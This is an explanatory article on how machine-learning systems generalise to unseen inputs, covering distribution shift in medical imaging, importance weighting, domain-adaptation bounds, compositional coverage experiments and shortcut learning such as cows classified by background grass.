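# Context coverage, generalisation to unseen inputs, and the gap between narrow AI and general intelligence

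## What narrow AI, general intelligence and context coverage mean

In machine learning, generalisation is a system's ability to act correctly on inputs that differ from the examples it learned from. Every useful AI system generalises to some degree, because real inputs almost never match a training example exactly. The degree varies greatly, and some systems handle only inputs that closely resemble their training examples, while people routinely manage in places they have never visited and at jobs they have never done. Researchers have long used this difference to distinguish narrow AI from general intelligence, but they still dispute whether it is the main difference between the two.

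### A tumour detector at a new hospital

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect breast cancer in microscope images of small squares of lymph-node tissue. The networks were right 93.2% of the time on new images from the three hospitals that had supplied the training images, but 70.3% of the time on images from another hospital. Half the images in each test contained tumour, so guessing would have scored 50%.

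A classifier learns from the images in its training set, and its developers measure it on a test set of images they held back. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which used the same data, the training set held 302,436 squares from 30 slides, ten per hospital. The familiar test set held 33,560 other squares from the same 30 slides. The unfamiliar test set held 85,054 squares from ten slides at a hospital that had supplied no training images.

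Behind a training set stands a training distribution: the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the examples come. Koh and colleagues write it as a weighted sum. Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ stand for the images that each training hospital produces, with its own stains, scanners and patients. The training distribution is then

q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + q₃P₃

where each weight q is one hospital's share of the examples and the weights add up to one. A distribution shift is a difference between this mix and the inputs met in use.

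Sometimes only the weights of the groups change between training and use. A classifier of toxic online comments in the same collection was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% of the time on its worst group when comments were grouped by the demographic they concern. On a website with many comments from that group, its error rate would be far above the average. In other cases, a model is used on images from a hospital that had zero weight in training. These images are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that is absent or almost absent from the training distribution.

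The shift may not account for the whole 22.9-point fall. Koh and colleagues point out that inputs from the new place may be harder, and the two tumour scores come from different slides. For wheat detection, they controlled for this by testing on the same unfamiliar fields twice, once after training that included some images from those fields and once after training that did not. Accuracy was 63.3% with the images and 49.6% without them, a gap that harder photographs cannot explain. They also chose their ten datasets because performance dropped, and they list others in which a real change of place or time lowered performance only slightly.

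On the tumour task, broad prior training narrows the gap between hospitals considerably. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, took eight models already trained on large image collections and fitted a simple classifier on top of each, using labels from one of the five hospitals in the same tissue collection. Koyun then tested each classifier on the other four hospitals and scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour square above a random normal one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The weakest model averaged 0.885 and the best 0.996.

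A model can rank unseen cases well and still make poor decisions about them. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a chest X-ray network ranked cases of edema, or excess fluid, with an AUROC above 0.82 at a new hospital. But with the cut-off its developers had tuned at the old hospital, it detected 0.8% of those cases, down from 42.4%.

### What a random split measures

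Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling the available images and setting some aside. This random split has a real merit: the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so the score is a fair estimate of accuracy on further images from that distribution. The same property limits it. Suppose accuracy at the three training hospitals is a₁, a₂ and a₃. A random test set estimates

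q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + q₃a₃

and accuracy at a fourth hospital, a₄, does not appear in the sum, because its weight is zero. A test set ten times larger would pin down the sum more tightly and would still leave a₄ out.

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, show how badly testing a model only within its training pool can mislead. They took a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays and trained a classifier on file properties such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings, without the images themselves. They first tested it by cross-validation inside the training pool, which repeats the split between training and test data so that every file is used once for testing. Its balanced accuracy at detecting pneumonia, the average of its success rates on sick and healthy children, was 0.992. On the collection's official test set, which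 differs measurably from the training pool, it scored 0.496, no better than chance.

The remedy is to decide what will be new when the system is used, and to split the data on that basis. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, call this matching the independent unit to the deployment target. If the system will be used on new patients, all of a patient's records belong on the same side of the split. If it will be used in new hospitals, whole hospitals must be kept out of training. For a claim about new people, they count 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 cases. Repeating a bad split many times makes the result look stable without correcting it.

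By that standard, the familiar tumour test was easier than it looks, because its squares came from the same slides used in training. The 93.2% result therefore does not estimate performance on new patients, even at the same three hospitals. Some of the fall at the fourth hospital may be due to new patients and slides as well as a new laboratory.

External validation tests a finished system on data from a place or source that supplied none of its training data, so it goes further than any split of one collection. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared networks inside and outside the hospital systems whose data trained them. Internal performance was significantly better in three of five comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. Testing at a single external hospital is still limited,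 because results can differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that identify eye disease, whose AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. A developer who tested the networks only at the most favourable one could have overestimated their performance elsewhere.

### Three kinds of novelty

"New to the system" covers several situations, and they make very different demands.

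The mildest form of novelty in an input is a new example of a familiar kind, such as a square of tissue that the network has never seen, from a hospital, stain and scanner in its training data. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets tests how well the network handles such examples.

The next case is a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose hospitals A and B used different makes of scanner during training, and A then buys B's make. The network has been trained on images with A's staining and on images from B's scanner, but never on an image with both. It may handle the new images if it learned to treat staining and scanner separately, but it may not if it learned each hospital's look as a single pattern.

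*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle is a new kind of task with its own rule, so more practice on earlier puzzles does not supply the rule of the next one. The solver must infer the rule, typically from three worked examples, and then produce the right output for a new grid.

Some real cases fall between these categories. For example, a fourth hospital might use a stain that none of the training hospitals used, which is more than a recombination but much less than a new task.

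*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) grades systems by the novelty they can handle. Local generalisation means handling new points from a known distribution that training has sampled densely. Chollet's example is a network that can distinguish cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the builders could not have foreseen. A car that drives itself anywhere would qualify, as would a robot that could enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before.

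The tumour networks had local generalisation but lacked broad generalisation. A new kind of task, in the sense of the grid puzzles, requires at least some extreme generalisation. New combinations do not fit neatly into this scheme. A change of scanner requires only local generalisation if the builders expected it and sampled for it, but broad generalisation if nobody foresaw it.

A situation can be new to a system but not to its developer. For example, a driving program may never have encountered snow in training but still have a rule for snow that an engineer wrote. Chollet therefore distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. Only success in the second kind shows that the system coped without help built in beforehand. As of 2019, Chollet doubted that even the most advanced AI had reached broad generalisation.

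### Narrow and general

Narrow AI is AI that performs well on a specific task or a small fixed set of tasks. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 Stanford University report, classes AlphaGo as narrow because the trained program could only play Go, although the method that produced it was general. "Narrow" therefore describes the range of tasks a finished system can do, not how well it does them. The report also classed every leading AI application of its time as narrow, a judgement that doesn't cover later systems.

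A working definition of general intelligence is the ability to learn to do well at a wide range of tasks, including kinds of task that neither the system nor its builders prepared for. Without that last condition, developers could meet the definition by training a system on each task in a long list, which would only give it many narrow skills.

Definitions of intelligence are disputed. Chollet notes that two dozen prominent psychologists gave differing answers when asked to define it in 1986, and that a 2007 survey of the AI literature gathered about 70 definitions. Nearly all stress skill at particular tasks or the ability to adapt across many, but often not both. Chollet emphasises how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and has proposed a formal measure of this efficiency. Rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ in how much weight they give to skill, adaptability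 and efficiency.

### Context coverage and why contexts multiply

A context is the set of circumstances in which an input arises, including place, equipment, population, task and time. Context coverage is the share of contexts a system meets in use for which its training gave it enough evidence to act correctly. It is an informal umbrella term with no agreed unit, so two people could report different shares for the same system if one counted every hospital once and the other weighted hospitals by their number of patients.

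Coverage depends as much on how a system is used as on the system itself. If a hospital classifier is used only where it was trained, its coverage may be close to complete. If its makers then sell it to fifty more hospitals, its coverage may fall even though the software has not changed.

"Enough evidence" need not include an example from every context. A network whose answers do not depend on stain colour can learn from one laboratory and work in many. Koyun's best model comes close to this, having ranked tumours almost perfectly at hospitals that had supplied none of the classifier's labels. Chollet and colleagues use a related but narrower term, knowledge coverage, for how well a model's training material represents the subject of a task.

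Collecting an example of every context is a natural ambition, and it fails on arithmetic. Take a camera system that has to recognise objects out of doors, with invented but modest numbers:

| Circumstance | Possible values | Contexts so far | Images needed at 100 per context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lighting | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| Camera model | 10 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Country | 50 | 2,000 | 200,000 |

Each new circumstance multiplies the total. Adding five kinds of weather and four seasons would bring it to 40,000 contexts and four million images, and lens dirt, camera height and the age of the buildings could be added too.

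Real datasets thin out just as quickly when divided by context. The wildlife dataset that Koh and colleagues used has 203,029 photographs from 323 fixed cameras, or about 630 per camera. If each camera's photographs were spread evenly across months and hours of the day, there would be about two for each combination of month and hour, and fewer if they were also divided by weather or species. Koh and colleagues write that collecting training data from every relevant domain, such as every hospital or camera, is "often infeasible". It is impossible for contexts that do not exist yet, such as a camera installed after the training set is complete.

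Examples of every value are much easier to collect than examples of every combination. The three circumstances in the table have 64 values between them, and 50 well-chosen images, one per country with the lighting and camera varied, would show every value at least once. But they would leave 1,950 of the 2,000 contexts without an example. Performance in those contexts depends on how the learning method generalises from the lighting, cameras and countries in the 50 images to combinations that none of them contains.

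## What training data can settle about inputs never seen

Developers can repair one kind of mismatch between training and use without collecting anything new. If the training examples include every context but in the wrong proportions, the developers can make the scarce ones count for more. Here are invented numbers for a classifier that will work in three contexts:

| Context | Share of training examples | Share of inputs in use | Accuracy | Weight (use ÷ training) |
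|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 95% | 40% | 98% | 0.42 |
| B | 5% | 40% | 80% | 8 |
| C | 0% | 20% | 50% | undefined |

On the training mix, accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%. In use it is 0.40 × 98% + 0.40 × 80% + 0.20 × 50% = 81.2%.

The last column gives each context's importance weight, which is its share of use divided by its share of training. Developers multiply each example's contribution by the weight of its context, so an image from B counts eight times and an image from A counts less than half. For a single input x, the weight is p_use(x) / p_train(x). *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits the method to work by Shimodaira in 2000 and describes it as widely adopted for covariate shift, a distribution shift in which some inputs become more or less common while the right answer to any given input stays the same.

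For C the weight would be 0.20 divided by zero, and no reweighting can fix this because there are no examples from C to multiply. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version. The weighted training error equals the true error for every classifier if the training data cover everything that occurs in use. Otherwise it is too low for every classifier, provided the measure of error is always above zero, as common training losses are. In the example, A and B contribute 0.40 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.8% to the error, but the true error is 18.8%, and the missing ten points all come from C. A developer who has measured A and B perfectly but has no labels from C can say only that accuracy in use lies between 71.2% and 91.2%.

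Even for B, weighting has drawbacks. Of the 1,000 training examples, 50 come from B, and after weighting they carry half the total weight. One image from B counts as much as 19 from A, so a few wrong labels among those 50 could noticeably distort the result. By a standard formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the 1,000 weighted examples give about as much precision as 190 equally weighted ones. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) makes the general point that weighted estimates become erratic where training examples are scarce, and that the method does not apply where there are none.

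Deep neural networks add a further difficulty, because a large network can often get every training example right, and multiplying an error close to zero by eight leaves it close to zero. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights affected such networks early in training but that the effect then faded. Other training settings, such as a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, but the right amount of penalty has no obvious connection to the intended weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on small artificial datasets and on photographs, with the same outcome. Reweighting is therefore more dependable for estimating a finished network's accuracy from held-out examples than for training a better network.

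Fang and colleagues offer a remedy for contexts like C. They take a small labelled sample from the place of use and separate the inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't. They apply weights for the first group and train directly on the labelled examples in the second. This works in their experiments, but it does so by adding labelled examples from C to the training data, so training then covers C.

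### What unlabelled inputs add

A hospital that is about to install a classifier may have thousands of its own images and no expert labels for them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such images can establish. Let S be the source, where the labelled training data come from, and T the target, where the classifier will work. Let H be the set of rules that the learner can choose among. For every rule h in H,

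target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A further small term, which shrinks as the samples grow, allows for estimating d from a limited number of inputs.

Source error is the ordinary error rate on the distribution that supplied the training data. A random split estimates it well.

The divergence d(S, T) compares only the inputs, so measuring it requires no labels. Any two rules in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs of rules. If two rules in H always agree at the training hospitals but disagree on 30% of images at the new one, half the divergence is at least 0.30. In practice, developers can approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the divergence is small.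 If it separates them perfectly, half the divergence is 1 and the bound is useless, because no error rate exceeds 1.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. When λ is large, no rule in H works well on both the source and the target, so training on the source cannot be expected to find one.

The bound follows from three inequalities, where h\* is the best joint rule. First, the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree on target inputs. Second, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on source inputs plus half the divergence. Third, their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors, because wherever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

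Computing λ requires the right answers on the target, because λ includes the error of h\* there. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then given to a new user. Developers can use the new user's unlabelled inbox to measure how different the mail looks, but not to find out whether this user regards a shop's weekly newsletter as spam. The usual assumption is that people broadly agree about spam, which makes λ small. That is probably reasonable, but it cannot be tested until the new user marks some messages.

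The bound can be very loose as a forecast. In the example with contexts A, B and C, source error is 2.9%. If inputs within each context look the same in training and in use, and some pair of rules disagrees on exactly the inputs from A, then half the divergence is 0.55, because A makes up 95% of training and 40% of use. The bound therefore guarantees an error of at most 57.9% plus λ, while the true error is 18.8%. The bound is more useful for showing which facts a prediction depends on, and which of them unlabelled data can supply.

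A few labelled examples from the target domain help considerably. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed learners that minimise a weighted sum of the two errors, α × target error + (1 − α) × source error. The best α depends on how many labelled examples come from each domain and how different the domains are. On a task of classifying opinions as positive or negative, choosing α this way beat both training on either domain alone and weighting every example equally.

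### Why a better algorithm does not remove the problem

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can use the unlabelled inputs to guarantee a way around λ. In their simplest construction, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Training uses the odd-numbered points, where the right answer is always "no". In use, the inputs are the even-numbered points, where the right answer is always "yes". The learner may choose any rule with a single cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above. Any such rule splits the two sets in almost the same proportions, so the divergence is close to zero. No point appears in both sets, so no input's right answer changes between training and use. Yet a rule that is right on the odd points is wrong on nearly all the even ones.

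The theorems extend this to every learning algorithm. If either the divergence or λ is large, every algorithm has tasks on which, with probability at least one half, it will be wrong at least half the time. This holds for any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, even if the right answer to each input never changes. When both quantities are small, ordinary training on the source is enough.

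Reweighting fares no better in this setting. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner can again choose only a cut-off. Training inputs are spread evenly. The right answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. In use, every input lies above 0.9. Ordinary training settles on a cut-off of 0.7, which is wrong on 10% of the training data and on every input in use. Reweighting ignores everything below 0.9, moves the cut-off to 1, and gets every input in use right. Now keep the same training data and the same unlabelled inputs, but let the right answer above 0.9 be "no" in the new place. Ordinary training is now right every time and reweighting is wrong every time. The learner received identical information in both cases. (Here the right answers do change between places. For the theorem, Ben-David and colleagues interleave the training inputs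 with those in use, as on the line of odd and even points, so that they need not.)

Johansson and colleagues give a more realistic example of the same problem. A square has four quarters, and the right answer is "yes" in the upper half and "no" in the lower half. All the training examples come from the upper left and the lower right, so "upper" and "left" both predict the answer without error. If the new inputs come from the other two quarters, the rule based on height is always right and the rule based on side is always wrong. The training labels and the unlabelled new inputs give no reason to prefer either rule. A learner that settles on "left" has learned a shortcut, a rule that predicts well in the training contexts but isn't the intended one.

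None of this makes success in a new place unlikely. Koyun's best model ranked tumours almost perfectly at four hospitals that had supplied none of its classifier's labels. The theorems mean that such a result depends on a fact about the task, such as tumours looking alike everywhere, that no one can establish from the source labels and the new images alone.

### Coverage by substitution

The bound gives a single figure for all inputs from a new place, so it does not identify which unseen inputs a system will handle. A more precise answer is possible for inputs made of separate parts, because the parts may have appeared in training in other combinations. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives such an answer for sequences of fixed length.

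Take a customs office whose duties depend on the good, the country it comes from, and the year. The office first assigns each pair of good and country to a hidden band. The band and the year then determine the duty. A learner never sees the bands, only these eight duties:

| Good and country | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shoes from Peru | 5% | 7% | | |
| Tea from Chad | 5% | 7% | 9% | |
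| Lamps from Fiji | | | 9% | 12% |
| Silk from Oman | | | | 5% |

Shoes from Peru and tea from Chad appear together in two years and have the same duty in both. If the learner treats them as interchangeable, it can infer that shoes from Peru have a 9% duty in year 3, as tea from Chad does. Tea from Chad and lamps from Fiji also have the same duty in the one year they share, which is weaker evidence. If the learner accepts it, it can infer a 12% duty in year 4 for tea from Chad, and therefore for shoes from Peru as well. It can also fill in years 1 and 2 for lamps from Fiji. Silk from Oman shares a year only with lamps from Fiji, and their duties differ, so the learner has no match from which to fill in silk's other three years.

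Formally, two fragments of an input are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k settings in the training data and the output is the same in every setting they share. The substitution graph has a point for every possible input and a line between any two that differ only by a swap of functionally k-equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of a training set is every input that some path in this graph connects to a training example. In the customs table, 1-coverage fills five of the eight blanks, and 2-coverage fills one.

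The number k measures how strong the evidence is. Two goods in different bands might happen to carry the same duty in one year, but they are less likely to match in each of five years. Because k-coverage depends only on the data, a researcher can compute it before training any model. It is stricter than the usual check that all the parts of an input have appeared in training.

### What GPT-2 models learned from random tables

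To test the idea, Chang and colleagues built a task with the structure of the customs example but no meaning. It used 50 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) and two randomly filled lookup tables. The first table turned a pair of tokens into an intermediate token. The second turned that intermediate token and a third input token into the answer. Each input had three tokens, so there were 125,000 possible inputs. The researchers excluded 30% of the entries in each table from training, which left about 61,000 inputs that used only the remaining entries. They drew 10,000 of these and used them to train models from scratch with the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

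Accuracy stayed at chance level, about 1 in 50, on inputs that needed a table entry absent from training, however long training continued. The entries were random, so no learner could have worked out the missing ones.

The results inside coverage are more informative. Here every table entry had occurred in training and only the combination was new. The model got an input right sooner when more shared settings supported the swap that input needed, and inputs with weak support lagged even after tens of thousands of passes through the data. By the definition with k = 1, 5,000 training examples covered every test input of this kind, so a perfect reasoner willing to trust a single match would have needed no more. But models tested shortly after they had fitted the training set became reliable only at around 20,000 examples.

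The models' internal activity was consistent with this account. Pairs of tokens that led to the same intermediate value produced similar internal states, which were more alike when the evidence was stronger. When the researchers replaced one of these states with one from another input, the answer changed accordingly, so the model was using the grouping.

Chang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models struggle with rare facts and combinations. An input can belong to the training distribution but have so little support that it is, in practice, uncovered. Context B in the first example has the same problem because it barely appeared in the training data.

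### How much data full coverage takes

Chang and colleagues also proved how fast the data requirement grows for this two-step task. Let n be the number of different tokens, and suppose a learner generalises exactly as far as k-coverage reaches. Ignoring slowly growing logarithmic factors, the number of random training examples it needs to get every new combination of known table entries right grows as

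n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent is 2 when k = 1 and 2.25 when k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k, the amount of evidence the learner requires, increases. For k of 2 or more, smaller training sets are provably not enough on some tasks of this form. The number of possible inputs grows faster, as n³, so the learner does not need to see all of them. But at k = 2, doubling the number of tokens still requires nearly five times the data.

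The measured exponents fell within the predicted range, at 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. The exponent for Mamba, a model of a different design, was also within the range. Making the model about twenty times larger therefore did not slow the growth in the data it needed. On a task with two parallel lookups, for which Chang and colleagues proved no theorem, the exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.17 as the models grew. The claim that size makes no difference is therefore better supported for the plain two-step task.

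Some tasks are much harder to cover. Suppose each country in the customs example also adds its own surcharge in the second step. Shoes from Peru and tea from Chad may still belong to the same band, but they are no longer interchangeable, because the country affects the duty twice. The learner can swap goods only within one country and needs separate evidence for each country. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. Even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples in training, their models did not fully generalise in the training time that was ample for the simpler task. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did no better. One model eventually reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had learned separate groupings for each value of the ambiguous token and never formed a single hidden variable equivalent to the band.

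Writing out intermediate steps reduces the amount of data needed. When models were trained to produce the intermediate token before the answer, a simple form of chain of thought, the exponent on a three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76. The data needed then grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps, because each step had become a single lookup. Path ambiguity remained a problem. Knowing that two pairs share a band still doesn't show that the same duty applies to both when the country matters again.

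### Familiar operations in a new order

In those experiments the task stayed fixed and only the inputs were new. A user may also ask for a new sequence of familiar operations, as a programmer does with nearly every program. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to apply sequences of up to six operations to strings of letters. They then tested the models on sequences absent from training. "Direct" models learned only from final outputs, while "step-by-step" models also learned from the result after each operation.

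In one version the operations were random substitution tables, each replacing every letter with another. Direct models fitted the training sequences of operations perfectly and did well when the same sequences were applied to new strings. On new sequences they scored 0% at every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

The direct models scored zero despite having enough information, at least for sequences of two operations. Each table is one-to-one, so it can be run backwards. You can find the result of "table 1, then table 2" by applying "table 1, then table 3", undoing "table 4, then table 3", and applying "table 4, then table 2". If those three sequences were in the training data, the data fully determined the answer. Chang's models, by contrast, scored at chance because the answer could not be known.

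Other direct models seemed to generalise very well, and Pruthi and colleagues explain why. Picking out a word's vowels and then sorting them gives the same result as sorting the word and then picking out the vowels. The two sequences are composition equivalent, meaning they compute the same function, so a model that has learned one can answer the other without combining the operations. Using ordinary string operations, the researchers varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. The direct models' accuracy rose from about zero when no test sequence had an equivalent to roughly 80% when every one did.

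That result depends on a very loose definition of equivalence, which linked two sequences if their outputs matched on as few as 1% of strings. With a 95% threshold, models scored 84% on sequences that supposedly had no equivalent in training. The paper attributes this to weaker overlaps that the stricter definition missed, which is plausible. But it also means that many "equivalent" sequences differ on most inputs, so holding all of them out removes far more than duplicates. The 0% on random tables is cleaner evidence, because those sequences had no equivalents to begin with.

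Module coverage, the other factor in the study, concerns where each operation appears in a sequence. If sorting never comes first in the training sequences, a test sequence that starts with sorting is new even if every operation in it appeared in training. Pruthi and colleagues compared how often each operation occurred at each position in training and in testing, and did the same for neighbouring pairs. As the difference in positions grew, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models, so models that write out their steps still need varied training data. Step-by-step models also did worse on sequences much longer or shorter than those they had trained on, where the positions of operations shift too.

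The study includes one test on real code. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3-8B to predict the outputs of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, which contains several programs for the same function. Accuracy rose substantially when some versions of a function were used for training and others for testing, even after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings. It barely rose for functions with no version in training. The programs differed in other ways that the researchers could not control, and they don't claim that equivalence accounts for all of the gain. Still, a benchmark that counts a program as unseen because its text is new may be an easier test than it appears.

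### Routes that random tables close off

Random tables are useful because they leave a learner little to work with except substitution, but this also makes them unlike most of the world. Chang and colleagues used models trained only on short sequences of fixed length, each with exactly one right answer. A model trained on ordinary text has far more to draw on. The limit of chance accuracy outside k-coverage therefore applies to learning by substitution, but not to every kind of learning.

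They describe two other routes. One uses general properties of an operation. A learner that knows that addition gives the same result in either order can answer 7 + 5 after seeing only 5 + 7, without needing a shared setting. The other is reuse, where a system can apply what it learns about an operation at one point in a task to other points where the same operation occurs. In the two-lookup experiment, the tables were different, so there was nothing to reuse.

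*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can achieve by reusing its layers. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two similar lookups, one from the song to John Lennon and one from Lennon to Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of different layers. If it has stored the fact about Lennon's marriage only in early layers, it can't retrieve that fact once later layers have identified the performer. The paper compares this design with one that runs the input through the same layers several times.

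Researchers trained ordinary and looped transformers on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-step questions. None of the questions used a chosen 5% of the facts. The researchers then tested the models on two-step questions built only from that 5%. The ordinary transformers failed completely. The looped ones learned to answer, but only long after they had memorised the training set and mastered new questions about the other facts. With extra passes, they could also follow longer chains than any in training, though too many passes made the answers worse. The looped models had seen every fact in training, but they learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a training question.

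The gain is not always complete. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a plain looped transformer also learned every fact and training question perfectly but made errors when combining facts, especially outside the training distribution. The intermediate answer was available before the second pass, so where the model stored its facts cannot fully explain the errors.

Properties are the most important route for the tumour detectors. One property Chang and colleagues list is input irrelevance, meaning that some part of the input never affects the right answer. This may be true of stain colour in tumour detection. Images from three hospitals can show that stain colour did not matter at those three, but, as with λ, developers need labels from the fourth hospital to check that it doesn't matter there.

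## How a system learns a rule that works only in its training contexts

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the data alone doesn't determine which one a network learns. The network often learns the rule that is easiest for it to pick up. Its developers may not find out which rule it learned until it receives an input from a new context.

### Cows on grass

Suppose a developer trains a network on 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. At least three rules give the right answer for all 1,000:

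| Photograph | Number in training | Judge by the animal | Judge by the ground | "Cow" only if animal and ground both fit |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 500 | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | 500 | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | 0 | cow | camel | camel |
| Camel on grass | 0 | camel | cow | camel |

A random split cannot separate these rules, because the held-out photographs pair animals with ground in the same way.

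Training starts with a network that does little better than guessing, and repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Grass is green and fills much of the picture, so a rough average of colour is enough to separate the two classes. Using colour therefore reduces the error sooner than recognising a cow's body, which requires the network to find edges and combine them into legs and a head, for cows at any distance and angle.

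Success with colour then removes most of the pressure to learn anything else. With the usual training loss for a two-way choice, the strength of the correction from one photograph is

1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. When the network has no preference, m is 0 and the correction is 0.5. When m is 5, the correction is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. If colour alone brings every photograph to that point, little is left to drive the learning of a cow's shape. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) analysed it mathematically in *Gradient Starvation*.

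When shown a photograph of a cow on a beach, the network classifies it as a camel. It is applying its rule correctly, but the developer wanted a different rule. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed real image classifiers failing on cows at the seaside, and the same mechanism causes some failures in hospitals and on roads.

A few exceptions in the training set may not prevent this. With five cows on sand and five camels on grass among the 1,000 photographs, the ground still predicts the correct animal 99% of the time, and a large network can memorise the ten exceptions.

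### Shortcuts and underspecification

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and sorted rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on held-out ones. A shortcut works on both but fails on inputs from a different distribution. The intended rule works on all three. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. When the shapes could appear anywhere, the network still classified them by position. As an example from animals, they retell an old story of laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

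Copies of a model may all learn the same shortcut, or they may learn different rules. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting parameters. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on the usual test, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated images. Accuracy also varied more among networks for reading retinal scans when the images came from a type of camera absent from training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different predictors with equally good scores on held-out data.

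Retraining with new seeds is a simple way to discover that a rule depends on chance, but it will not reveal a shortcut so easy that every run learns it. Fifty networks trained on the cow photographs could all learn to rely on the colour of the ground, give the same answer for every new picture, and misclassify cows on a beach.

### Outline and texture

To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers need inputs for which the candidate rules give different outputs. For image classifiers, they often combine the outline of one object with the surface of another. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) describes such a test of VGG-19, a widely used image classifier. The network's first choice matched the shape for only 5 of 40 silhouettes filled with a different object's texture. On average, the shape's label ranked 209th among its possible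 answers. The network relied more on shape than on texture for tools and other rigid objects, and more on texture for animals. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes hundreds of pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, that people almost always labelled by shape and four classification algorithms tended to label by texture.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. They tested people and more than 200 networks, which differed widely in design and training, on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that some versions were black silhouettes and others showed a texture such as fur with no outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the internal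 details but destroyed the overall shape. No network fully matched the human pattern of results across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* mentions altered images that AI mistook for crossword puzzles.

The cause of the gap is less clear. In *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, Voss (2026) reports that the researchers argue the gap is structural and that neither data nor scale explains it. Their leading hypothesis, Voss adds, is that standard training on large image collections rewards relying on texture because textures and labels reliably occur together. But that hypothesis explains the gap largely in terms of data, as in the cow problem.

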